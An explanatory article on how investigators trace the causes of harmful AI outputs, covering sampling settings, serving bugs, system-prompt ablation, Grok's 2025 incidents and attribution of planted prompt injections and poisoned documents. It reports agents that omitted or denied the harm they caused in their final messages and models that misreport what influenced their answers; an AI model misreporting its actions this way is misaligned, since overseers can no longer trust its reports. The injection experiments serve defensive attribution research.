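Suppose the chatbot's answer about the painkillers can begin with "No", which is right, or "Yes", which is harmful. The logit for "Yes" is four lower than the logit for "No", and every other token is too unlikely to matter.

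| Temperature | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Yes" | "Yes" with a top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | Removed |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | Removed |
| 1.5 | 93.5% | 6.5% | Still possible |

At temperature 1, "No" passes the 95% threshold alone, so the sampler excludes "Yes". At temperature 1.5, "No" falls just short, so "Yes" is included. At temperature 1, "No" has a probability of 98.2%, so a threshold above that would include "Yes" there too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives 0.99 or 0.999 as the company's typical top-p, and both are high enough.

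These differences add up over a long output. If an agent made 100 separate choices like this one without top-p, the chance of at least one harmful choice would be about 3% at temperature 0.5 and 84% at temperature 1. But lowering the temperature can also make a harmful choice more likely. If "Yes" were four logits ahead instead of behind, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise its probability from 98.2% to 99.97%.

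### How many replays are enough

If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent replays is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, an investigator needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

An output with a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 replays, and one with a rate of 1 in 100 needs about 300.

A few replays without harm don't show that the harm rate is low. Wang and colleagues calculate that with no harm in 15 runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is still about 20%. With no harm in 30 runs, it is about 11%. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one customer in ten would give none in 15 replays about a fifth of the time.

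Comparing two configurations can take many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 3% to 4%, an investigator would need more than 5,000 runs of each configuration. For a rise from 1% to 19%, about 50 runs of each would be enough.

### Tests that implicate the settings

The most direct test is to run the same input through the same weights at the incident's settings and at the reference settings, then compare the harm rates. In the painkiller example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 without top-p increases the rate from 1.8% to 6.5%, so τ is 4.7 percentage points. With a top-p of 0.95, the same change increases it from zero to 6.5%. Because the effect of one setting depends on the other, they are worth testing separately and then together.

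Another test compares greedy with sampled output. If the greedy answer is harmful, the harm doesn't require a random draw, so blaming chance makes little sense. If the greedy answer is safe but some sampled answers are harmful, the harm depended on sampling. But a safe greedy answer doesn't show that the model is safe, because greedy decoding would skip a harmful token with a probability of 49% if a safe one had 51%. The Feynman experiment is a reason to run the greedy version more than once.

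Decoding settings can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen found that refusals by four small models varied with temperature and seed, although larger models may behave differently. A single refusal or failure to refuse is weak evidence of what a model usually does.

Outsiders often can't run these tests on the newest commercial models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if programmers set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. OpenAI rejects a temperature setting on requests to GPT-6 Astra, according to LiteLLM's *GPT 6 Astra*, a documentation page for software that connects to many companies' models. The restriction rules out one possible cause, since a pharmacy that can't change the temperature can't have caused the harm by setting it too high, but the developer's default might still have contributed.

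### Holding the random draws fixed

To ask whether a different temperature or prompt would have prevented one particular output, the investigator can reuse the random draws, as Chatzi and colleagues do with the Gumbel-max method. At each step, the sampler draws a random number $u_{i,t}$ for every possible token *t* from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability $d_{i,t}$ and picks the token with the highest total:

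$$t_i = \underset{t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\,\bigl(\log d_{i,t} + u_{i,t}\bigr)$$

Over many draws, each token is selected in proportion to its probability. This method represents the randomness in a single draw as a set of numbers, which lets the investigator store and reuse it.

In the painkiller example at temperature 1, "Yes" starts four points behind "No", so it is chosen only if its random number is more than four points higher than that of "No". Suppose it was five points higher. At temperature 0.5, the gap would have been eight points, so the same random numbers would have produced "No". At temperature 1.5, the gap would have been only 2.7 points, so they would still have produced "Yes". Random numbers rarely differ by enough to overcome a gap of eight, so lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have prevented about 98% of the "Yes" answers given at temperature 1.

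The same method works for a change in the text, but it requires a record of the generator's state at each step. Reusing the seed is not enough, because if the new input has a different number of tokens, the random numbers no longer line up with the same steps. In a demonstration by Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story in which a Captain Lyra finds treasure but loses everyone she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The wording diverged almost at once with new random draws, but with the original draws the story stayed the same for a while, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love.

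Since the draws were the same, the new name must have changed the ending, even though it seems irrelevant to the plot. Likewise, if the harm disappears after someone removes a suspicious phrase from a prompt, an irrelevant edit might have had the same effect.

Reusing the draws normally guarantees that the original token is chosen again if the change has made it relatively more likely, but this guarantee can fail with top-p or top-k. In Chatzi and colleagues' tests on two small models, reusing the draws still kept the new text closer to the original than fresh draws did, with or without those filters. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that draws inferred from the text, as in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared. This biases the test towards finding that the output would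 have been the same anyway.

Investigators can also hold the random draws fixed and change the model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared randomness to compare different models, and investigators could use the same approach to compare a chatbot before and after an update.

### When bad luck is a cause

Whenever the harm rate is below 100%, a luckier draw could have given the customer a safe answer. But the sampler only draws from the probabilities it receives. In the painkiller example at temperature 1, the weights and the input gave "Yes" a probability of 1.8%, so if 100,000 customers ask the question, about 1,800 will get the wrong answer. Bad luck explains why this customer got it and the previous one didn't, but it doesn't explain the total. Some harms are not rare. When Wang and colleagues reran 15 of their rebuilt agent incidents 30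 times each, every one that had caused harm before did so again.

Decoding settings differ from luck because somebody chose them and they change how often harmful outputs occur. At temperature 1.5, the chatbot gives the wrong answer 3.6 times as often as at temperature 1. By the 1 − 1/RR formula, the higher temperature accounts for at least 72% of the wrong answers at that setting. It is reasonable to call the higher temperature a cause of those answers, relative to a temperature of 1, while the rest might have happened anyway.

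Top-p is a harder case. A threshold of 0.95 would have blocked "Yes" at temperature 1, so its absence was a cause of the output relative to a system that had it. But the tendency to answer "Yes" would still be in the weights. If another customer worded the question so that "Yes" came within about 2.9 logits of "No", its probability would rise above 5% and it would pass the filter. A stricter top-p may be a sensible repair, but the investigator would still need to find out why the model gives "Yes" a non-negligible probability.

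### When the serving software is at fault

Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the model, even though the weights, the text and the chosen settings are all correct. In August 2025 users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
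| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | A speed optimisation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare | Rollback on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25–26 August | A compiler bug could make the sampler lose the most likely token | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

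The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. By then, the growing number of complaints had led Anthropic to open an investigation. Anthropic credits users' reports of specific changes and odd outputs with helping to isolate the faults.

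Output corruption had the most recognisable symptoms. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it releases changes.

The token-selection fault was the hardest to pin down. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the sampler sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. Some steps of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely. In August 2025 engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which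 operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

Engineers first saw this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, then noticed that complaints about Claude Opus 3 matched it. They isolated it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on the Google AI chips Anthropic was using. This comparison works like a matched control because only the hardware changed. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution.

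To users, all this looked like a worse model. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and many people saw no problem. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status log, records the incident as resolved on 17 September.

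An investigator who replayed a bad answer from August on the repaired servers would probably have found nothing wrong and might have blamed chance. Replays during the incident could also have been misleading, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Several bad answers in one conversation were therefore not independent evidence of a bad model. The sample sizes above are valid only if runs are independent, so it is safer to spread replays over separate sessions and different times of day.

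Even a detailed explanation from the company may not convince people who cannot check it. In April 2026 users again complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse, and Anthropic published another postmortem. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and had cancelled their subscriptions.

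## Testing the system prompt and the user's message

A prompt's text is the easiest candidate cause to test. If the pharmacy's chatbot keeps approving the two painkillers in replays, the pharmacy can delete a line of its system prompt and replay the conversation within minutes. Showing that the deleted line mattered is harder, because almost any edit to a prompt can change the output.

### Removing one instruction at a time

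A careful test has five steps:

1. Recover the full input exactly as the model received it, including anything that software added.
2. Remove or replace one instruction and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the original and the edited version many times each and compare the harm rates.
4. Make a neutral edit, which is a change of the same size in the same part of the prompt that leaves the suspected instruction alone, and run that version too.
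5. Put the instruction back and check that the harm returns.

Suppose the pharmacy suspects the line "Be brief and reassuring", which stands next to a line giving the opening hours. The results might look like this:

| Version of the system prompt | Wrong approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 |
| Without "Be brief and reassuring" | 12 |
| Without the opening hours (neutral edit) | 58 |
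| With "Be brief and reassuring" restored | 61 |

The fall to 12 suggests that the instruction contributed to the harm. The neutral edit makes it unlikely that deleting any text would have had the same effect, and the return of the harm makes it unlikely that the server changed during the test.

The first step is easy to get wrong because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, a system prompt comes with every use of the developer's own interface but may be absent when programmers connect to the model directly. Someone who sends the customer's question straight to the model may therefore be testing a different configuration from the one the customer used.

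Deleting lines also won't reveal a missing instruction. If the pharmacy's old prompt had a line telling the model to refer questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist, and somebody removed it, no line in the current prompt is responsible. The investigator has to compare the two versions and restore the lost lines one at a time.

Replacing an instruction with a paraphrase, unlike deleting it, can help show whether its meaning or its exact wording led to the harm. If "Be brief and comforting" produces as many wrong approvals as "Be brief and reassuring", the meaning is probably responsible. If the wrong approvals disappear, the exact wording mattered.

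### Searching a long prompt

Testing each line of a 64-line prompt separately, with 100 runs per version, takes 6,400 runs. The investigator can instead halve the prompt by removing 32 lines at once. If the harm stops, at least part of the cause was in those lines. Repeating this on smaller and smaller groups isolates a single responsible line in about six rounds, or 600 runs.

Halving gets more complicated when two lines can each cause the harm. Suppose the prompt contains both "Never alarm a customer" and "Always sound positive", and either one is enough to keep the harm rate near 60%. Deleting either line alone has no visible effect, so an investigator who tried only single deletions would wrongly rule out both. The rate falls only when both lines are deleted.

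One remedy is to shrink the prompt in steps. The investigator removes a group of lines, leaves it out if the harm still occurs, and repeats this until only a short prompt that produces the harm is left. The investigator then deletes those few lines from the full prompt. If the harm persists, the rest of the prompt contains a redundant cause, and the investigator repeats the search there.

In the opposite case, two lines are harmful only together. Removing either half of the prompt may then stop the harm. If so, the investigator restores both halves and removes smaller pieces.

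Each round relies on noisy harm rates, so one unlucky result can misdirect the search. Investigators should retest the line it ends on with fresh runs, including a neutral edit and a restoration, before attributing the harmful output to that line.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* automates this kind of search. The method needs a model, a prompt, a classifier that labels each output (as toxic, for example) and a threshold for how often the label may appear. It first runs the prompt many times to measure how often the label appears. If the rate is above the threshold, it replaces each word or sentence in turn with underscores and runs the prompt again. If masking a single piece brings the rate below the threshold, that piece counts as an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining pieces,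 smallest first, until it has found five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. Every explanation is minimal, meaning that masking only part of it would not bring the rate below the threshold.

Sometimes an output depends on a combination of sentences in the prompt. One prompt in the study was a long, sarcastic argument about the right to own a dog, and two models continued it in a strongly negative tone. Masking one sentence at a time did not bring the score to the threshold, but masking two sentences about what is "immoral" together did.

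For toxicity, the researchers took 1,000 unfinished sentences from a public collection and ran each 100 times on two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. Most of the sentences never led to toxic text. They then searched for explanations of the worst ones, with a threshold of 5 in 100.

Only some of the results make sense. A sentence beginning "Under Bannon, Breitbart published a call" led to toxic text in 9 of 100 LLaMA runs. Masking "Bannon" brought that to 0, but so did masking "Under", which is hardly a toxic word. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a 9% rate would almost never produce 100 runs without toxic text. Perhaps a blank at the start of the sentence was enough to change what the model wrote, but the algorithm has no neutral edit to check this.

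Luck is a bigger problem close to the threshold. OLMo's score for the same sentence was 6 in 100. If that was its true harm rate, a change with no effect would score below 5 about 28% of the time. The words listed for OLMo had scores of 0 or 1, but the algorithm would have accepted a 4.

The study's work on negative tone does include something like a neutral edit. Rewording the sentences that the algorithm had picked out lowered the average score from 0.39 to 0.28. Rewording the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, which is most of the same improvement. Part of the reason is that in about a third of cases the random choice included a sentence the algorithm had also picked.

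The comparison between the two models is the most useful result for attribution. An unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 LLaMA runs but only 3 of 100 OLMo runs. This sentence is clearly a cause of LLaMA's toxic output when compared with an ordinary sentence. LLaMA's weights are also a cause when compared with OLMo's, because the same text rarely led to toxic output on OLMo. The unfinished sentence about "Hillary", by contrast, led to toxic text equally often on both models. An investigator who tested only LLaMA could not have distinguished these two cases.

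Sometimes the search finds no explanation. The researchers take this as a sign that the behaviour is the model's default and does not depend on the wording. That is reasonable if the prompt is short and the search is thorough, but the search can also find nothing when the prompt contains redundant instructions and time runs out before the algorithm tries the right combination.

### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

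On 14 May 2025, Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, began making unrelated remarks about "white genocide". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes another to a question about a different player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

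The users' questions had nothing in common, which already suggested that the cause was something every request shared, such as the weights or the system prompt. The prompt was more likely because the pattern started and stopped suddenly, and a prompt is much quicker to change than the weights.

Late the next day xAI confirmed this in a statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI wrote that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

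The explanation fits the timing and the odd, uniform content of the replies. But xAI described no tests, and its statement did not identify who had edited the prompt or include the added words. Outsiders therefore could not put those words into a prompt and see whether they had this effect. They also couldn't tell how much the change explained. Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll around the same time, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

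### Grok and "MechaHitler", July 2025

Two months later Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI explained much more in a thread. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the thread at length, and *Groks instructies* reproduces more of it.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update began adding an old set of eleven instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., after about 16 hours. To find the responsible lines, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation is a removal test like those described above. The company blamed three lines:

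- one telling Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct"
- one telling it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering
- one telling it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread and to set aside its core values to engage the user. The company deleted the added instructions, simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and confirmed the problem was gone.

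| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text blamed | A change to the prompt, not quoted | Three of eleven added lines, quoted |
| Removal test | None described | "Multiple ablations and experiments", without harm rates |
| Neutral edit | None described | None described |
| Replay after the repair | None described | Yes, of the original posts and threads |

The July account is much better evidence. Deleting the text and replaying the original threads is close to the right test, and the company also said that no other service using its models was affected. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi also relayed reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account was posting about Hitler. If both used the same weights, this is a natural comparison in which mainly the surrounding text differed.

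Still, xAI did not publish how many runs it made or how often they produced harmful output. It called the three lines the "main culprits", which leaves open whether each could cause the harm alone or only in combination.

PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also told Grok, in its published system prompt, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* notes that this instruction was separate from the three blamed lines. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed a directive on 8 July, the same day it switched the bot off. Because the two changes to the text ended almost together, Grok's recovery alone can't separate their effects. xAI's ablations could have separated them, but only xAI has seen the results.

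Fine-tuning was another possible cause, and it was thezvi's default guess before the detailed explanation came out. Thezvi doubted that the published line about political correctness could have caused all this, and was confident that it would not have done so in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Grok's first official reply had also mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved".

xAI's answer was that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true when the comparison is the same model without the added lines. Compared with a model that would have ignored them, Grok's weights were a cause too, just as LLaMA's were in the toxicity experiment. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published the following month, the company wrote that earlier generations of Grok had been susceptible to "hijacking via injected instructions". Those are instructions from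 attackers, not from xAI's own software, but the admission makes it harder to treat the model as a neutral bystander.

Publishing the system prompts let outsiders test their effect on Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version sold to businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's political slant.

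The published prompt lines were not enough to establish what happened on 8 July, because they did not include the lines blamed for it. Software had added those lines on the way to the model. Outsiders also could not examine the training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* criticizes xAI for having released little about its training data or alignment methods.

A week later Grok called itself "MechaHitler" again, for a different reason. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI reported that Grok 4 had no surname and searched the web when someone asked for one. It sometimes found a viral meme about the July incident and repeated the name. xAI dealt with this by editing the system prompt, even though the problem came from the search results. A successful change to the prompt therefore doesn't show that the prompt was the cause.

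### "The user caused it"

On 9 July Elon Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A company can explain almost any harmful output this way, because nearly every output follows a message from somebody. Whether the message was an important cause depends on what kind of message it was.

Some users ask ordinary questions, such as whether two painkillers are safe together. Others ask leading questions, such as "These are fine together, right? My sister takes both." And some deliberately try to get around the chatbot's restrictions, for example by claiming to be from the pharmacy's software team and ordering it to approve every combination.

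The test is to replace the user's message with an ordinary request for the same information. If the chatbot wrongly approves the painkillers in 20% of runs after the ordinary question and 25% after the leading one, the leading words added little. If the rates are 0.1% after the ordinary question and 70% after the deliberate attack, the attack was a major cause. The test doesn't establish who is legally at fault.

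A user's ordinary request can also be a cause of the harmful output. In the agent incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the harmful step was often part of the assigned task.

In Grok's case, Musk's explanation was at best incomplete. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Users had also long provoked chatbots, so provocation alone can't explain why Grok failed so badly that day. xAI later described a smaller role for users, whose posts supplied the hateful material while the added lines made Grok go along with it.

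If a prompt produces a harmful output 1% of the time, someone who tries it 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one, and can then post a screenshot of that reply without the others. As thezvi points out, the examples of Grok's behaviour were obviously selected, and messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions that a screenshot would not show. An investigator therefore needs the complete log and the number of attempts.

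A paraphrase test shows whether the harm depends on one user's wording. The investigator collects many ways of asking the same thing, preferably from real users, and runs each of them repeatedly. Suppose 40 wordings of the painkiller question get 25 runs each, and 3% of all the answers are harmful. That average could come from very different chatbots:

| | Fragile trigger | General tendency |
|---|---|---|
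| Harm rate by wording | 60% for two wordings, 0% for the other 38 | 3% for every wording |
| Harmful answers per wording, out of 25 | About 15 for two wordings, none for the rest | Usually 0 to 2, rarely more than 3 |
| Where to look next | What the two wordings share | System prompt, weights and other shared causes |

Running only the original customer's wording 1,000 times could not distinguish these cases, because it would give a rate of 60%, 0% or 3% for that wording without showing how often other customers' wordings produce the harmful output. When the number of runs is limited, testing more wordings is usually better than repeating the same one.

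A prompt's wording can affect the output a lot even when the meaning stays the same. In another part of the work on prompt-counterfactual explanations, OLMo wrote news stories from 100 headlines rich in words that the algorithm had flagged, and a classifier labelled 49.8% of the stories right-leaning. After the researchers replaced those words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the share fell to 31.4%. They did not try replacing other words in the same headlines, so some of the fall may come from rewording in general.

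The paraphrases need checking. The same researchers warn that a chatbot asked to rewrite a hostile message may make it more polite. The harmful output might then disappear because the tone changed. A paraphrase of a leading question must also be leading, or the test compares two different requests.

### The model's own account

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works to ask a chatbot why it answered as it did. They gave models short factual questions, each with a suggested answer, and asked them to state at the end what their answer had relied on. When a model gave the suggested answer, the researchers asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as an influence if the model then gave that answer at most once, and as making no difference if it gave the answer three or four times. They left out cases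 where it gave the answer twice.

The score was balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of real influences credited} + \text{share of non-influences not credited})$$

A model that always credits the suggestion, never does, or answers at random scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. When a suggestion had changed their answer, nine of them credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had mattered, but also in 65% of those where it had not. In Bayesian terms, a statement from GPT-5 mini crediting the suggestion multiplies the odds that it mattered by only 0.71/0.65, or about 1.1. For GPT-5.5, which credited the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it had mattered and 23% of those where it had not, the factor is about 2.4, which is useful but modest.

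Training can make models' accounts of what influenced their answers more accurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on their own answers, with the closing statement corrected to match the removal test, and balanced accuracy on users' suggestions rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. But the improvement barely extended to notes in the system prompt, where Qwen3-8B went from 0.62 to 0.63 and the larger Qwen3-14B got slightly worse. The training data didn't include such notes, so adding them might help. For now, these models' accounts are least reliable about the influence of the system prompt, which users usually can't see. The questions were also short and factual, and an account of a long conversation may be harder to get right.

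Agents are unreliable even about what they did, which should be easier to report than why they did it. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. The researchers therefore ignored the agents' accounts and used ordinary code to check for missing files, sent emails and other traces.

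Grok's statements about itself were similarly mixed. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports that in May Grok wrote that it had been "instructed to accept white genocide as real", though Futurism could not verify every screenshot of this kind. xAI's statement later supported the general point. Grok also attributed the change to a "rogue employee", although xAI had not said who made it. In July, when a user accused xAI of building in bias, Grok replied that "No code was changed for bias".

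Such replies are still useful leads when they can be checked. If a chatbot quotes an instruction, its operator can search the recorded input for those words. If they are there, the operator can remove them and rerun the conversation. A story about a rogue employee has to be checked against the company's records, because a model can learn of such a person only from its training or from text in its context, such as other people's guesses on X.

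## Testing retrieved text, tool outputs and the agent's surroundings

A chatbot often reads far more text than people type into it. The pharmacy's software may send the model fifty leaflets and web pages along with the question about the painkillers, and any of those documents could have led to the wrong approval. An investigator could remove one passage at a time and replay the conversation, as with the lines of a system prompt, but testing 200 passages with 100 runs each would take 20,000 runs.

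Most methods for long contexts therefore skip the replays. They compute the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer when some passages are removed, which takes one pass through the network per version. But they measure the probability of only one exact wording. If removing a leaflet leads the chatbot to approve the painkillers in different words, the probability of the recorded answer falls even though the harm rate hasn't changed.

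### Finding the passage behind an answer

Suppose two leaflets are relevant to the wrong answer. Each might list the combination as safe, so either is enough. Or one might name the drug in the customer's tablet while the other wrongly says that this drug is safe with the second painkiller, so the model needs both. For simplicity, let the probability of the recorded answer be 1 when the model has what it needs and 0 otherwise.

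| Score for a leaflet | Either leaflet is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: the fall in probability without it | 0 each | 1 each |
| Alone: the probability with nothing else in the context | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the passages in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the probability when it is added. Only this score credits both leaflets in both situations. It can't distinguish the two situations, though, and they need different repairs. Deleting one leaflet is enough if the model needs both, but not if either will do.

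The number of possible orders grows so fast that investigators can only sample a few, and even that is slow. Gradient methods are quicker. They calculate how much the answer's probability changes when the numbers representing each token change slightly, but the results are noisy in long texts. Citation methods ask the model which passages it used. The model's answer has the weaknesses of any account a model gives of itself, and an attacker's text can mislead the model further.

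Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, make Shapley values affordable by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most important of 200 passages, their method works like this:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups. Here that gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single passage.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
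4. Split each remaining group in half and score the halves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until five single passages are left, which takes six rounds of scoring in all.

A passage that matters only in combination with another adds nothing in orders where it comes before the other. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of each group's contributions. It also runs the search with scores from leaving each group out and from testing each group alone, then gives each passage its highest score from any of the three methods. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage if there are no more of them than the search reports, and if the output appears either whenever any of them is present or only when all of them are. Real cases may not meet these conditions.

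To measure accuracy, they needed cases with a known cause, so they planted text that made Llama 3.1 8B answer wrongly. In some tests they inserted an instruction five times into documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words. In others they added five false documents per question to a database, from which the system retrieved 50 texts. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer method on the same data. Precision in the table is the share of the five reported passages that contained planted text. The ranges cover three datasets.

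| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Precision, false documents | Seconds per answer, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 | 7–11 |
| Citation by the model | 0.21–0.25 | 0.61–0.74 | 2–3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 182–464 |
| Alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 4–5 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 sampled orders | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 418–1,043 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 359–645 |
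| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 19–44 |

Plain Shapley values computed from 20 sampled orders were about as accurate as TracLLM, but on the longest documents they took 71 minutes per answer, while TracLLM took 11.

On planted instructions, the alone score does as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, because each copy of the instruction was enough by itself to produce the output. Leave-one-out fails for the same reason, since the other four copies remained when one was removed. TracLLM's extra computing time is worthwhile when texts work only in combination. In a test with two such texts and GPT-4o mini, the alone score found 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the false documents, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. For that test, the researchers measured how closely new outputs matched the wording of the recorded one instead of using GPT-4o mini's probabilities.

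Deleting the reported passages is a withdrawal test. On one set of documents with three planted copies, deletion cut the rate of attacker-chosen answers from 77% to 3%.

AttnTrace is faster because it uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. These weights spread out when several passages support the same answer. AttnTrace therefore averages over 30 random samples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and counts only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage. A high weight doesn't prove that the answer would change without the passage, so a removal test should still follow.

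Outsiders cannot see the attention weights of closed models, so Wang, Geng and colleagues ran the analysis for GPT-5's answers on Llama 3.1 8B. The analysis found 92% of the planted passages, and removing the text it flagged cut GPT-5's rate of planted answers from 60% to zero. This is encouraging, but a blunt planted instruction probably stands out in any model. If GPT-5 had misinterpreted an ambiguous leaflet that Llama interprets correctly, analysing Llama could easily point to the wrong passage.

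In one test, Wang, Zou and colleagues used TracLLM to trace a real mistake. Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions at the top of search results, once advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke on the discussion site Reddit. Given the answer and 303 comments from the discussion, TracLLM ranked the joke first. The researchers again used Llama in place of Google's model, and they already knew which discussion to search.

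TracLLM always returns as many passages as the investigator asks for, even when none of them affected the answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest also computing the answer's probability with an empty context. If the pharmacy's chatbot is likely to approve the painkillers even without any leaflets, much of the cause is in the weights or the rest of the prompt.

### From answers to actions

An agent's context grows as it works, because every tool output and action becomes part of the next input. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) feed this history back to the model one item at a time and record how much each item raises the probability of the action under investigation. They then remove single sentences from the items with the largest effect. In one case, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest rise in probability came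 from an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had unexpectedly saved and earned money.

The researchers constructed only eight cases, so this shows how the method works more than how accurate it is. The scores also depend on order, because an item that repeats earlier information will raise the probability less. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, also from 2026, points out that a single action can contain several decisions. One passage may explain why an agent issued a refund and another why it chose that account, so there may be no single passage responsible for the action.

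All these methods look for text that made the output more likely, but many agent incidents involve no suspicious text. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents that harmed somebody outside a test. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and the agent did roughly what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard in its surroundings, such as a test database that was also the live one.

### Turning an incident report into an experiment

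To test such hazards, Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents and ordinary code that turns an incident report into a causal claim. The claim has five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent, and the resulting harm. The hazard's effect on a given model is again τ, with the hazard as the candidate cause. To estimate τ, the system builds the environment with the hazard and a matched control without it, runs agents in both, and uses code to check whether the harm occurred. The comparison has to meet five conditions.

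| Condition | What it requires | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm in the incident version | A deliberately reckless script causes it |
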